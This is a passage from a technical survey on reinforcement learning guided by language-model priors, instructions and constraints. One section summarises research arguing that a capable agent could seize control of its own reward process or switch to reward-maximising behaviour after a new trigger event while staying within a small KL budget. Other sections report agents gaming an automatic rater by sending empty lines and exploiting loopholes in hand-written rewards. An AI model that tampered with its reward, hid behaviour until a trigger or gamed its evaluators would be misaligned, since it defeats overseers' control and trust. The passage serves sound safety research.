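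The formula is not useful for planning an experiment. Even for a problem with 10 steps, 100 situations and 10 actions, it gives an upper limit of 10¹² episodes to get within 1 point of the best return, before counting the constant, the logarithms and ε_LLM. The algorithm might learn far sooner. To set λ, the designer also has to know ε_LLM in advance, which is how far the prior is from a policy that nobody has found yet.

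### What the SLINVIT scores measure

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested SLINVIT, a simplified version of LINVIT that searches a few steps ahead, rather than LINVIT itself. In ALFWorld, SLINVIT asks the language model for its top k next actions, tries each one in a copy of the game, and repeats this once from every resulting situation. It then carries out the two-step sequence with the highest score. The score is the estimated value of the final situation plus λ times the sum of the language model's probabilities for the actions.

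SLINVIT completed 130 of 134 household tasks (97.01%). Reflexion, in which a language model reflects in words on its failed attempts, completed 124 (92.54%). Both used GPT-3 models. SLINVIT also did better than competing methods at writing database queries and shell commands.

These are good results for a search method, but they don't test the theorem. SLINVIT has no uncertainty bonus and doesn't learn a policy over many episodes. It also uses the model's probabilities instead of their logarithms, so an unlikely action loses at most λ, whereas a logarithmic penalty has no limit. In ALFWorld, the value estimate comes from a program that calculates what share of the goal's conditions the agent has met. A language model wrote this program and a person checked it. The program gives the search a measure of progress at every step, although the game rewards only the finished task.

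The theorem's samples are training episodes, while SLINVIT's are the attempts it makes while solving a task. With at most ten samples per database query, SLINVIT succeeded 52.80% of the time, compared with 52.61% for ReAct, a simpler method that alternates reasoning and actions. With 30 samples, the rates were 64.02% and 53.67%. The extra search raised SLINVIT's success rate, but this is no evidence that a better prior reduces the amount of training.

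### Guidance that fades

An agent that always chooses from a language model's suggestions can't go beyond them, so designers who only want a faster start usually try to make the model's influence disappear during training. *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (Wu, 2024) proposes doing this by using the model to set the initial Q-values. The language model writes a program that produces examples of situations and actions with estimated Q-values. The agent's network learns these estimates before training starts, and the ordinary updates then gradually replace them. The agent corrects an estimate that is too high by trying the action, but one that is too low may last longer because the agent has little reason to try that action.

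*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead guides the agent's actions for a short period. Its method, GuidedSAC, builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions that rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour somewhat random. One language model reviews recent attempts and assesses whether the agent needs help. Another writes a short program whose output is added to the agent's action. The agent learns from the resulting experience in the usual way, and its objective does not include the guidance.

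In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine can climb a steep hill only by rocking back and forth to gain speed. Because using the engine reduces the reward, ordinary soft actor-critic learned to stand still. An agent given a bonus for visiting new situations found the solution after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC received help only between steps 50,000 and 53,000, solved the task right after the help began, and kept rocking the car after the help ended.

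Ma and colleagues also varied the length of the guidance from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Very short guidance had little effect because it produced too small a share of the agent's training data. Guidance that lasted too long kept the agent from finding better solutions of its own. Their proof that GuidedSAC reaches the best policy assumes that the guided agent does at least as well as the unguided one in every situation. In practice, whether that assumption holds depends on the language model stopping its guidance at the right time.

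In another test, a simulated humanoid with 17 joints had to move forward. Ordinary soft actor-critic learned to move in quick, small hops on one leg. GuidedSAC, whose program suggested a wave-like motion of the legs, learned to run on both legs. The guidance influenced the style of movement as well as the speed of learning. Running also earned more reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have kept running if hopping had earned as much.

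Some designers expect the influence to fade without any schedule. In Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the agent keeps a memory of successful attempts and of plans from a language model. PPO normally learns from the advantage A, and the method replaces this with

A + ξU,

where U measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches a useful plan in memory and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. Nourzad and Joe-Wong argue that U matters early on, when the advantage estimates are poor, and becomes negligible as they improve.

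The formula doesn't guarantee that the memory's influence will vanish. As an agent approaches its best policy, the advantages of the actions it takes tend towards zero, so a constant ξU would become relatively more important. If an alternative is better by 0.02 but the remembered action receives an extra 0.05, the agent will keep repeating the remembered one. The influence vanishes only if ξ shrinks or the memory adapts until U no longer favours the worse action.

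In preliminary results, the method learned faster than the others in Frozen Lake but ended with the same return. In DoorKey, a longer task in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, it stayed ahead of ordinary PPO. It completed 95.3% of new DoorKey games, statistically indistinguishable from the 97.0% of a method that consults a language model throughout training.

### An agent that lost what its teacher had taught it

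Agents can also lose the benefit of guidance as it is phased out. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to defend a simulated computer network against an intruder. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter language model trained in cybersecurity. With a carefully written prompt, the model defended the network better than an agent trained with PPO alone.

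The student was a network with just 64,910 parameters. Its loss included −log π(a_teacher), which is large when the student gives the teacher's action a low probability. In one version, Tholl and colleagues gradually reduced this term until only the reward was left. The student performed about as well as the teacher at first, then got steadily worse, and by around episode 2,000 it was no better than the agent trained without a teacher. In another version, the student learned only from the teacher for 240 episodes, then stopped learning and maintained its performance.

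Tholl and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between the teacher's policy and the one that the reward encourages. But they measured performance with that same reward, and the teacher's policy scored higher. An ideal learner would have had no reason to give it up, unless a detail such as discounting made the policies rank differently during training. The learning process is more likely at fault. Even when the agent ran without a teacher for 50,000 episodes, its average never stayed above the frozen student's.

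They tried seven remedies, none of which consistently beat the teacher. Four changed how they trained the critic, the network that estimates returns in PPO, for instance by training it in advance. Lowering the learning rates and withdrawing the teacher more slowly only delayed the decline. Another version replaced the teacher's single recommendation with a probability for every action and used a KL penalty, much as instructPPO does. It did worse at first and better than the other versions later, but never reached the teacher's level.

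The difference in algorithms may help explain the contrast with MountainCar. Soft actor-critic stores its experience and keeps learning from the guided steps after the guidance ends. PPO learns only from recent episodes, so once the teacher's term is gone, its updates no longer use any information from the teacher. The tasks differ in many other ways, though, and neither study tests this explanation.

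### Instructions meant to last

A reward that merely permits an instructed behaviour is not enough to maintain it after training. In the cyber-defence study, the student lost the teacher's behaviour even though the reward favoured it. Two Hanabi agents with an established convention are more likely to keep it, because an agent that drifts away from it immediately scores less with its partner. But if a robot is told to keep left in an otherwise empty warehouse, any small error in its Q-values can move it to the right, and no loss of reward will bring it back.

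Such a drift would also be hard to notice. Tholl and colleagues saw the decline because the scores fell, but if keeping left and keeping right earn the same reward, the robot's return stays flat even as it stops following the instruction. A designer therefore has to measure instruction-following separately from return, and keep measuring it after λ reaches its final value.

The simplest protection is to stop training while the agent still follows the instruction, as with the frozen student, but then the agent can't improve any further. Tholl and colleagues repeated their comparison on nine other networks, and on the one with seven computers, the agent without a teacher overtook the frozen student after about 700 episodes. If training has to continue, the designer can keep λ above zero, as Hu and Sadigh did, or keep mixing instructed examples into the agent's experience. A permanent list of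 candidates, as in DQN-Prior, would be stricter. If every candidate complies with the instruction, the agent can't learn to disobey it, even when following it would be a mistake.

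## What a penalty for leaving the prior cannot guarantee

Keeping λ above zero penalizes disobedience but doesn't rule it out. A well-trained agent will disobey whenever the extra return exceeds the KL penalty.

### What disobedience costs

Suppose the prior gives a disobedient action a probability of one in a million. A policy that always takes this action at some decision diverges from the prior by ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, so the penalty is 13.8λ. At λ = 0.15, the initial weight in instructQ, the penalty is about 2.1 points of return. If the prior gives the obedient action a probability close to 1, the penalty for obeying is almost zero, so disobeying gives a higher penalized return whenever it earns more than about 2.1 extra points.

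The soft optimum π_λ goes from rarely taking an unlikely action to almost always taking it as the action's value rises over a narrow range. With the same prior and λ, it takes the one-in-a-million action 0.08% of the time if the action is worth 1 extra point, 38% if it is worth 2, and 99.8% if it is worth 3.

A designer who wants the penalty to outweigh a gain of 10 points needs a λ of at least 0.72. But at that weight, a harmless exception with a prior probability of 1% incurs a penalty of 0.72 × 4.6 ≈ 3.3 points. The agent would pass up many good moves only because they are unlikely under the prior.

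With the yes/no prior from Hanabi, the penalty for disobeying is far smaller. Even at the start of instructQ's training, it is only 0.15 more than the penalty for obeying. This is enough to choose between two equally good conventions, but a single card in Hanabi is worth a full point. Every action with a "no" also gets the same penalty, whether it is harmless or disastrous. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the same odds formula to show more generally that when the prior gives two outputs equal probability, the reward alone decides between them, even if it ranks them wrongly.

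### When the prior predicts trusted people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a capable agent could behave harmfully with only a small KL divergence from its prior, even if that prior was trained on records of people who would never do the harmful thing.

The argument starts from a reward that differs slightly from what the designers want, so that policies earning nearly the highest possible reward are harmful. For example, an agent might seize control of the process that sets its reward. The penalty is meant to keep the agent away from such policies.

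The argument also assumes that the prior is a prediction of the trusted people's policy. Training brings the prior close to that policy, and the penalty keeps the agent close to the prior, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the people's policy. Suppose the people never press a certain button, the prior gives pressing it a probability of 1%, and the agent presses it 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the prior is zero and the people's divergence from the prior is only about 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

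The next premise is that a good predictor can't rule out behaviour in situations it has never observed. Cohen and colleagues prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, there is a modified version with an added clause that makes it maximise reward once some event E has happened. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so if the clause takes Δ bits, the modified program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.

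When E happens, the predictor therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a share of at least 2^−Δ. The total penalty for switching to that behaviour is then at most Δ ln 2 nats over the rest of the episode. If the clause took only 20 bits, the minimum share would be about one in a million and the maximum penalty 13.9 nats.

A capable agent could imitate the prior without penalty until some new, easily described event E occurs, such as the clock reaching a round number, and then switch to different behavior. More training data would help very little, because there will always be simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

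The theorem doesn't show that 10 or 20 nats would be enough in practice. The clause has to include a search procedure, the reward function and a description of E, which would probably take at least hundreds of bits. However, its length doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, while the total divergence designers allow often grows with the number of decisions. An average of 0.05 nats per decision adds up to 500 nats over 10,000 decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

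### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation of 256 tokens, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each reply from the student, a separate model rated how positive it sounded, between 0 and 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Mixtral also served as the prior for the teacher's lines.

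They first tried a constant penalty per token but couldn't find a workable weight. Once the agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer mattered, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. So they switched to a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

A hard limit on KL divergence from the prior is stricter than a penalty because no amount of reward can justify exceeding it. But it still allows large changes in probability. Under a limit of 10 nats, the probability of an event can rise from one in a million to about 76%, and at 13.8 nats the event can become certain.

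The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty lines. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply, which the rating model scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used little of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies and therefore more rewards into the conversation. Agents with 10 nats could only partly force the pattern of empty lines. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty lines stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

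GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated Mixtral's own better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. These results come from six training runs in one environment. The researchers discarded a seventh run because its agent had learned too little.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small budget to push a predictor into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do what the prior does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent is probably further from real people than from Mixtral. They could not measure this directly.

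The paper acknowledges that current systems were too weak to show the full failure. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The agent's policy of staying silent was simple for reasons specific to silence, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the most rewarding policies tend to be simple.

### A pessimistic prior

The proposed remedy changes the prior and keeps the KL penalty. The designer keeps a set of predictive models that still fit the data well enough, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If three plausible models assign an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the pessimistic prior assigns it 0. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help.

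If the set includes the true model of the trusted people, the pessimistic prior never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any policy within a given KL limit of this prior is therefore within the same limit of the people's own policy. The prior gives zero probability to an action they would never take, so a policy that might take it incurs an infinite penalty, which no reward can outweigh.

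This guarantee requires people to be available when the agent asks for help, though the probability of asking tends to zero over time. It also limits how far the agent can improve on what people do. The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such a prior at a useful scale. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the same explanation of the data might be missing from all the models.

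There seems to be no direct published reply to the theorem. Later work has applied pessimism to the reward instead. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty clearly helped language models trained on an ordinary learned reward. With a reward model trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, the models did better without the penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward of this kind,

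−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and the average runs over the possible values of the uncertain reward r. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 10 and β is 1, the agent is credited with about 0.7 points instead of 5. This makes a dubious strategy less attractive, but it leaves the prior as permissive as before.

### How far the argument applies to an instruction

Hu and Sadigh's yes/no prior doesn't predict anyone's behaviour, and the agent can disobey it for little penalty in familiar situations too. GPT-J's prior for Say-Select comes closer to the theorem's assumption, since it predicts how a text containing the instruction would continue. But GPT-J learned from general text, not from records of trusted players.

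An agent can take one large penalty for disobeying and then continue with little further penalty only if the prior takes its earlier behaviour into account. The Hanabi prior doesn't, so the tenth act of disobedience is penalised as much as the first. At λ = 0.15, the total penalty for ten of them is 1.5 points more than for obeying. A current language model that read the whole game could interpret a more complex instruction, but it might also treat a run of disobedient moves as a sign that more will follow, as Mixtral did with silence.

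Whether a high reward is harmful depends on the task. In Hanabi, the designers want a high score, so the agent has little to exploit. The warehouse robot has to detour around the staff, but its reward leaves them out, and the shortest routes are the ones the instruction should prevent. A simple robot would find these routes without the foresight that Cohen and colleagues assume.

### An overconfident prior

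A prior can also be too restrictive, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They studied simulated robots with continuous actions, whose priors came from expert demonstrations. The prior is a bell curve with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the KL divergence of the agent's own bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², is

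log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / 2σ₀² − ½.

The variance σ₀² is in the denominator, so when it is small, even modest disagreement produces a very large penalty. If the agent's mean is 0.5 away from the prior's, the squared distance contributes 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient, which determines the size and direction of each training update, contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀². For an action 0.5 above μ₀, the same reduction in variance increases this term from 50 to 500.

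Neural networks trained on demonstrations tend to produce priors that are overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Training fits the prior's variance to the experts' actions in the situations they encountered but does not directly constrain it elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance fell close to zero away from the demonstrations, where the network's suggestions were also worst. An ideal Bayesian predictor would be least certain there.

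One experiment isolated the effect of the prior's variance by fixing the prior's mean, which achieved 60% of the best performance, and training agents with the variance set to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns grew more slowly or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Their remedy replaces the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. The agent stays close to the experts' behavior where there is data and explores more freely elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, this method reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, about a quarter of the steps needed by the comparison method, AWAC.

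A second test on the door task gave several priors the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time on its own. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained agent succeeded almost every time. With the variances from neural-network methods, agents succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse. All of those variances had a floor of about 0.01, so a minimum variance isn't enough. The penalty still pulls the agent towards bad actions if the variance doesn't grow where the prior has little data. The Gaussian process takes more computing time. With 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training on one locomotion task took 47 seconds instead of 12.

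The yes/no prior can't fail this way because its log-probabilities never differ by more than β. A prior that uses a language model's own probabilities has no such limit, so if the model gives the best action a probability of one in a billion, the penalty for taking it is 3.1 points at λ = 0.15. The robot program in LAMARL corresponds to a bell curve with the same variance everywhere, so the penalty for departing from it is just as strong in situations that the program's author never considered.

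### Constraints stated in language

For behaviour that must not happen, the main alternative is to separate the prohibition from the reward. The designer defines a cost C, for example 1 for each violation, and asks for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy

E[ΣC] ≤ H,

where H is the number of violations allowed on average per episode.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) let people write these constraints in ordinary English. They collected 984 constraints for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. One example is "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." One network learned to mark the forbidden places in the agent's view, and another learned to act on these marks. The first network needed examples with the violations labelled, so someone still had to define each constraint formally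 for training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement. GPT-3.5 first rewrites the constraint in a short, clear form. A smaller language model then turns the constraint and a description of the current situation into two lists of numbers, and the program predicts a violation if they are similar enough.

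The agent maximises its return minus α times the predicted violations. Unlike λ in instructRL, the weight α rises as long as predicted violations exceed H. If breaking the rule starts to bring a higher return, the penalty for breaking it rises too.

On a map filled with lava except for one winding path, the agents still broke their constraint an average of 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 without the rewriting step. On another map, 89.8% of the violations the program predicted were real, and it caught 98.0% of all real violations. The false alarms made some agents more cautious than agents trained with the true costs. The missed violations are more worrying, because an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to find whatever the program overlooks.

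Some rules depend on a whole sequence of events, and the agent may learn of a violation only at the end. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, trained a model to compare the text of a rule with everything the agent has done so far, and to assign part of a violation's cost to the earlier steps that led to it. With more than 200 such rules, their agents' violation rates were up to four times lower than those of agents that received only the true cost at the end, though they note that the rate was still not zero.

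These methods limit average cost, so with H = 0.1, an agent that causes one disaster in every ten episodes satisfies the constraint. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that limits on expected cost can't certify that any single action is safe. A shield can, by checking every action before the robot carries it out, but its guarantee holds only if its model of the robot's surroundings is accurate enough and it never stops checking.

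Researchers have started to build such checks from language. *From Words to Safety* (2025) translates written constraints into formal rules for a mobile robot and uses them to filter its movements. *STeP* (2026) uses formal rules about space and time to plan and monitor a robot arm's actions. In its tests, a task counts as a safe success only if the robot also obeys the additional instructions. Two comparison systems without formal rules often finished the task but violated those instructions.

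Translation errors also do more harm under a strict prohibition. Hu and Sadigh's agents could cope with a damaged prior because the reward could outweigh a wrong "no". If every "no" were a prohibition, one wrong answer could forbid the play that a hint was meant to request, and the agent could never learn to make it.

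## Training one agent to follow many instructions

Hu and Sadigh trained a new agent for each instruction, and adding a prior to a finished agent barely improved its play with instructed partners. An instruction-conditioned policy takes the instruction as an input, so it doesn't need a separate training run for each one. The probability of taking action a is π(a | s, c), where s is the agent's observation and c is the instruction or a code for it.

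Each training episode starts with a randomly drawn c, and the agent learns to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, c) ],

averaged over instructions as well as episodes. The reward r has to depend on c. Suppose a warehouse robot receives "keep left" in half of its episodes and "keep right" in the other half, but earns reward only for deliveries. It can ignore the instruction, always keep left, and still earn the highest possible return. Someone therefore has to supply a reward that depends on whether the agent followed the instruction, and has to do so for every instruction in the training set.

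### Rewarding an agent for following instructions

The simplest way to produce this reward is to check whether the task is done. For "put the bowl in the sink", a program can look up where the bowl is and give 1 point when it reaches the sink. The same program works for other objects and places. But it rewards only the result, so a robot that drops the bowl noisily into the sink gets the same reward as one that lowers it quietly.

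Some instructions have no result to check. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a team to prioritise defence and counterattack quickly when it gets the chance. The team never finishes doing this, and no simple rule can decide whether it followed the instruction. Training takes too many matches for people to judge each one.

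A designer can instead write a separate reward for each of several named behaviours, such as passing or keeping a compact formation, and let the instruction set their weights. The agent receives the weighted rewards throughout the episode. A few reward functions cover many styles, since eight behaviours with three weight levels each give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. But users can only request behaviours that someone has written a reward for.

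A language model can also judge the agent's behaviour, as GPT-3 did in *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The user describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples. After an episode, a program sends the model a text description of what happened, and the model's answer on whether it fits becomes the reward. The games were small enough for a short text to contain everything relevant. In one, two players negotiate over how to divide some items.

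Hu and Sadigh's work on Hanabi suggests two limits on such a judge. The language models they tried processed a full observation of the game poorly, and a judge would have to assess a whole series of observations. Hu and Sadigh also wanted to keep the model's biases out of training, whereas a judge's biases would directly affect the reward. An agent will learn whatever the judge mistakenly approves, much as Cohen and colleagues' agents learned to send empty lines because an automatic rater scored silence as neutral. Newer models can process much longer descriptions, but a single verdict at the end of a long match still doesn't show which of the agent's actions earned it.

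### Ten adjustable behaviours in football

Sun and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, used hand-written rewards. In their method, Language-Controlled Diverse Style Policies (LCDSP), reinforcement learning trains one policy to respond to numerical settings rather than language. A separate model, the interpreter, translates sentences into those settings.

They tested it in Google Research Football, a simulator, with five players on each side. The policy controls four players on its team, and a built-in program controls the goalkeeper. A match lasts 3,000 steps, and the policy chooses from 19 actions, such as a short pass, a shot or a sprint.

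The ten adjustable behaviours are winning, scoring, conceding, holding the ball, gaining possession, passing, spacing, formation, shooting and moving. The first eight each have a setting between 0 and 1. The setting for conceding is the size of the penalty for letting in a goal. Shooting and moving have on/off switches for particular types of shot and movement, such as shots from the goal area or dribbling.

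Before each training match, a program draws a set of values, ω. These values change the rewards and go into the policy network along with the observation. Every player on a team receives the team's rewards, no matter who made the pass or scored the goal. The policy trains with a version of PPO, first against the simulator's built-in opponent and then in self-play.

There are far too many combinations of settings to practise them all equally. LCDSP favours values at which the policy already acts decisively, which it measures by action entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a). The entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action in a given situation and ln 19 ≈ 2.94 if all 19 actions are equally likely. For each behaviour separately, the program draws the value ωᵢ with a probability proportional to

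exp( H_max − H(ωᵢ) ),

where H(ωᵢ) is the average entropy at that value and H_max is the highest such average. If the entropy at one value is 1 nat lower than at another, the program draws it e ≈ 2.7 times as often. No value can be more than 19 times as likely as another, so the policy continues to practise all of them.

Sun and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that a setting produces a distinct style. This sign is imperfect, because a team that always dribbled straight at the goal would have low entropy even if it ignored its settings. Their method still did better than uniform sampling at the same stage of training, with an average return across settings of 3.50 instead of 1.81 and an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 1,142 instead of 1,029. That 113-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 66% in a direct match, counting a draw as half a win.

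### From a sentence to football settings

The interpreter uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model that stays unchanged during training. The model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and another network uses them to calculate a first estimate Yᵢ for each setting. Another part of the interpreter takes a fixed description of each behaviour and produces two numbers, γᵢ and βᵢ. The final value for each setting is γᵢYᵢ + βᵢ.

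After training, this last step is a fixed rescaling of each output, although Sun and colleagues present it as a way to adapt the translation to each behaviour. The descriptions never change, so γᵢ and βᵢ are the same for every sentence. The step still reduced the error from 0.752 to 0.671, perhaps because it makes the network easier to train.

The training data consist of about 8,600 sentences describing six tactics, such as all-out attack or "park the bus", which means defending with nearly everyone. GPT-4 wrote the sentences, and people checked them. DeepSeek-R1 chose settings for each sentence, and GPT-4 reviewed its choices. Human experts then checked a random 10% of the results, along with any that GPT-4 had sent back.

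On the one-fifth of sentences held out for testing, the interpreter's mean error was 0.671, compared with 0.751 to 0.992 for three earlier methods. These figures are useful only for comparison, because the paper doesn't explain how the error is scaled. All the settings lie between 0 and 1, so always answering 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. The reported error must therefore be on another scale or be a sum over several settings. The test also covers only new wordings of the same six tactics, and the answers treated as correct are DeepSeek-R1's choices.

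Sun and colleagues tested 30 instructions per tactic, each in ten matches against opponents with random settings, to see whether the team's play changed. The differences were what a football fan would expect. With all-out attack, the team took more shots and scored more goals than with balanced play, but it conceded more. Parking the bus led to many draws. Tiki-taka, a style built on short passes, led to the most passes and possession. The evidence consists of these statistics, since nobody watched the matches to judge whether the team had followed its instructions.

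When general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the settings in place of the interpreter, the agent played in a broadly similar way. With the interpreter, it matched the tactics more closely but won less often than with most of these models. The interpreter's main practical advantage is probably its small size, which lets it process a sentence in about 0.09 seconds. A version using a language model six times larger reduced the error to 0.629 but took 0.79 seconds.

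A further test changed one setting at a time, with the other numerical settings at 0.5 and the switches on. Each row of the table compares two sets of 1,000 matches against the same opponent, which played with random settings.

| Setting | Measure per match | At 0 | At 1 | Win rate at 0 | Win rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | goals scored | 1.39 | 3.55 | 34% | 59% |
| Conceding | goals conceded | 10.91 | 1.02 | 22% | 54% |
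| Formation | goals conceded | 1.14 | 8.51 | 28% | 31% |
| Passing | passes | 131 | 150 | 50% | 47% |
| Spacing | passes | 163 | 118 | 50% | 33% |
| Winning | – | – | – | 53% | 57% |

The policy responds to its settings, but the settings don't work independently. Players who stand close together pass more than players who are rewarded for passing, so a good translation of the instruction "pass more" should also reduce the spacing between players. The setting for winning makes little difference, presumably because the rewards for scoring and not conceding already teach the team to win.

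Some settings make the team play much worse. A team that isn't penalised for conceding lets in almost 11 goals per match and wins only 22% of the time. The team follows the tactic a user asks for, even when it is a bad one.

### Agents that take requests as numbers

*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward but no language. Its agents, developed at Sony, receive requests as numbers, so a player who wants the agent to save fuel sets a weight instead of writing a sentence. An interpreter like LCDSP's could translate sentences into these weights, but the paper doesn't test one.

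The main experiments use the reward

r(s, a, θ) = r_task(s, a) + Σ θᵢ rᵢ(s, a),

where r_task stays the same throughout training, each rᵢ rewards one style, and the weights θ are the request. A positive weight encourages a style and a negative one discourages it. Some requests set a target or a limit instead, such as a step length.

The agent's value function also takes θ as an input, which makes it a universal value function approximator. It needs θ because the value of an action depends on the request. For example, hitting an enemy with a spear is worth more when the request is for close combat than when it is for traps.

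The agents learn from stored experience. In one of the games, when Capobianco and colleagues retrieve a stored step, they also calculate the reward it would have earned under four other randomly drawn requests, and train the agent on all five versions. This works because a request changes only the reward, not how the game responds to an action. Without the extra versions, the agent won less often and followed requests less closely.

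### Choosing what the agent practises

An agent can learn a style only if it practises in situations where the style matters. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, saving tyres matters little at the start of a race, when the tyres are new. Capobianco and colleagues therefore started training episodes with tyre wear from 0 to 75% and varying amounts of fuel. They also gave the agent information about tyre temperature and grip.

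At the strongest settings, the agent could drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but it was two to three seconds slower per lap. Two other settings controlled how much distance the agent had to keep from other cars. When that distance was smaller, it overtook and collided more often. Rewarding tyre wear instead of penalising it taught the agent to drift, sliding the car sideways through corners.

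In the humanoid test, a simulated body had to walk forward. Each request combined one of three arm poses with a step length between 0.3 and 0.65 metres. Training episodes started with the body upright, so the agent didn't have to learn to stand up. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the arms and the steps each matched the request about 95% of the time. An agent trained without the style rewards never matched the arm pose and matched the step length about 5% of the time.

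Horizon Forbidden West, an action game, was the largest test. The player controls Aloy, who fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons. The test used 18 style weights, and many of the styles conflict because Aloy can't use every weapon at once. In 87% of training episodes only one weight was nonzero, in 10% all 18 were random, and in 3% all were zero. When Capobianco and colleagues drew all the weights independently in every episode, performance fell sharply. It also fell when the single nonzero weight always had the same value, even though they tested the agent at that value.

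The researchers trained five agents and recorded 57,000 fights against 19 types of machine in three locations. Without a style request, the agents did about three-quarters of their damage with one powerful weapon, the Skykiller, and won 99.8% of their fights. When a request named a weapon, the agents did at least 98% of their damage with it.

The table compares the agent trained this way with specialists that were each trained on only one style. The style score is the share of damage that the agent dealt in the requested way. For canisters, it is the share of the machine's canisters that the agent removed.

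| Request | Style score | Win rate | Specialist's style score | Specialist's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close combat | 0.90 | 83% | 0.92 | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 92% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster (a weapon) | 1.00 | 88% | 1.00 | 91% |
| Damage while the enemy is stunned by a shock | 0.41 | 99% | 0.56 | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 96% | 0.34 | 65% |

For the first three requests, the agent that learned all the styles had a win rate only three percentage points below that of the specialists. For the last two, it won far more often than they did. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles helps the agent explore and helps its network learn the game better.

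The hand-written rewards also had unintended effects. The reward for removing parts didn't distinguish between detaching a part and destroying it, so the agents used the Skykiller's explosives to blow off several parts at once. Against the weakest machine, 57 of 1,140 fights ran out of time, probably because removing a part earned much more than depleting the machine's little remaining health, so the agents kept chasing the machine while they waited for a perfect shot.

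The agents also coped with some situations they had not practised. Against three new machines, they won 88–95% of fights, with style scores of 0.71–0.77. They won most often against the Dreadwing, which can fly, unlike any of the training machines. They did much worse against two tough machines at once, winning 23% of fights against a pair of Thunderjaws, compared with 75% against one. When a request combined a weapon or traps with a type of elemental damage, such as fire, the requested weapon or trap did the most damage in 15 of 16 combinations, and the requested element did in 12.

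### Measuring steerability

Steerability is an agent's ability to change its behaviour when its instruction changes. The most direct test is to change the instruction partway through an episode. A high success rate doesn't prove that an agent uses its instructions, because it can succeed without them if its surroundings always reveal the task.

Capobianco and colleagues switched the requested weapon during fights in Horizon Forbidden West. The agents, which act five times per second, took an average of 3.5 steps (0.7 seconds) to select the new weapon. They still won nearly every fight, although the request had never changed within a training episode.

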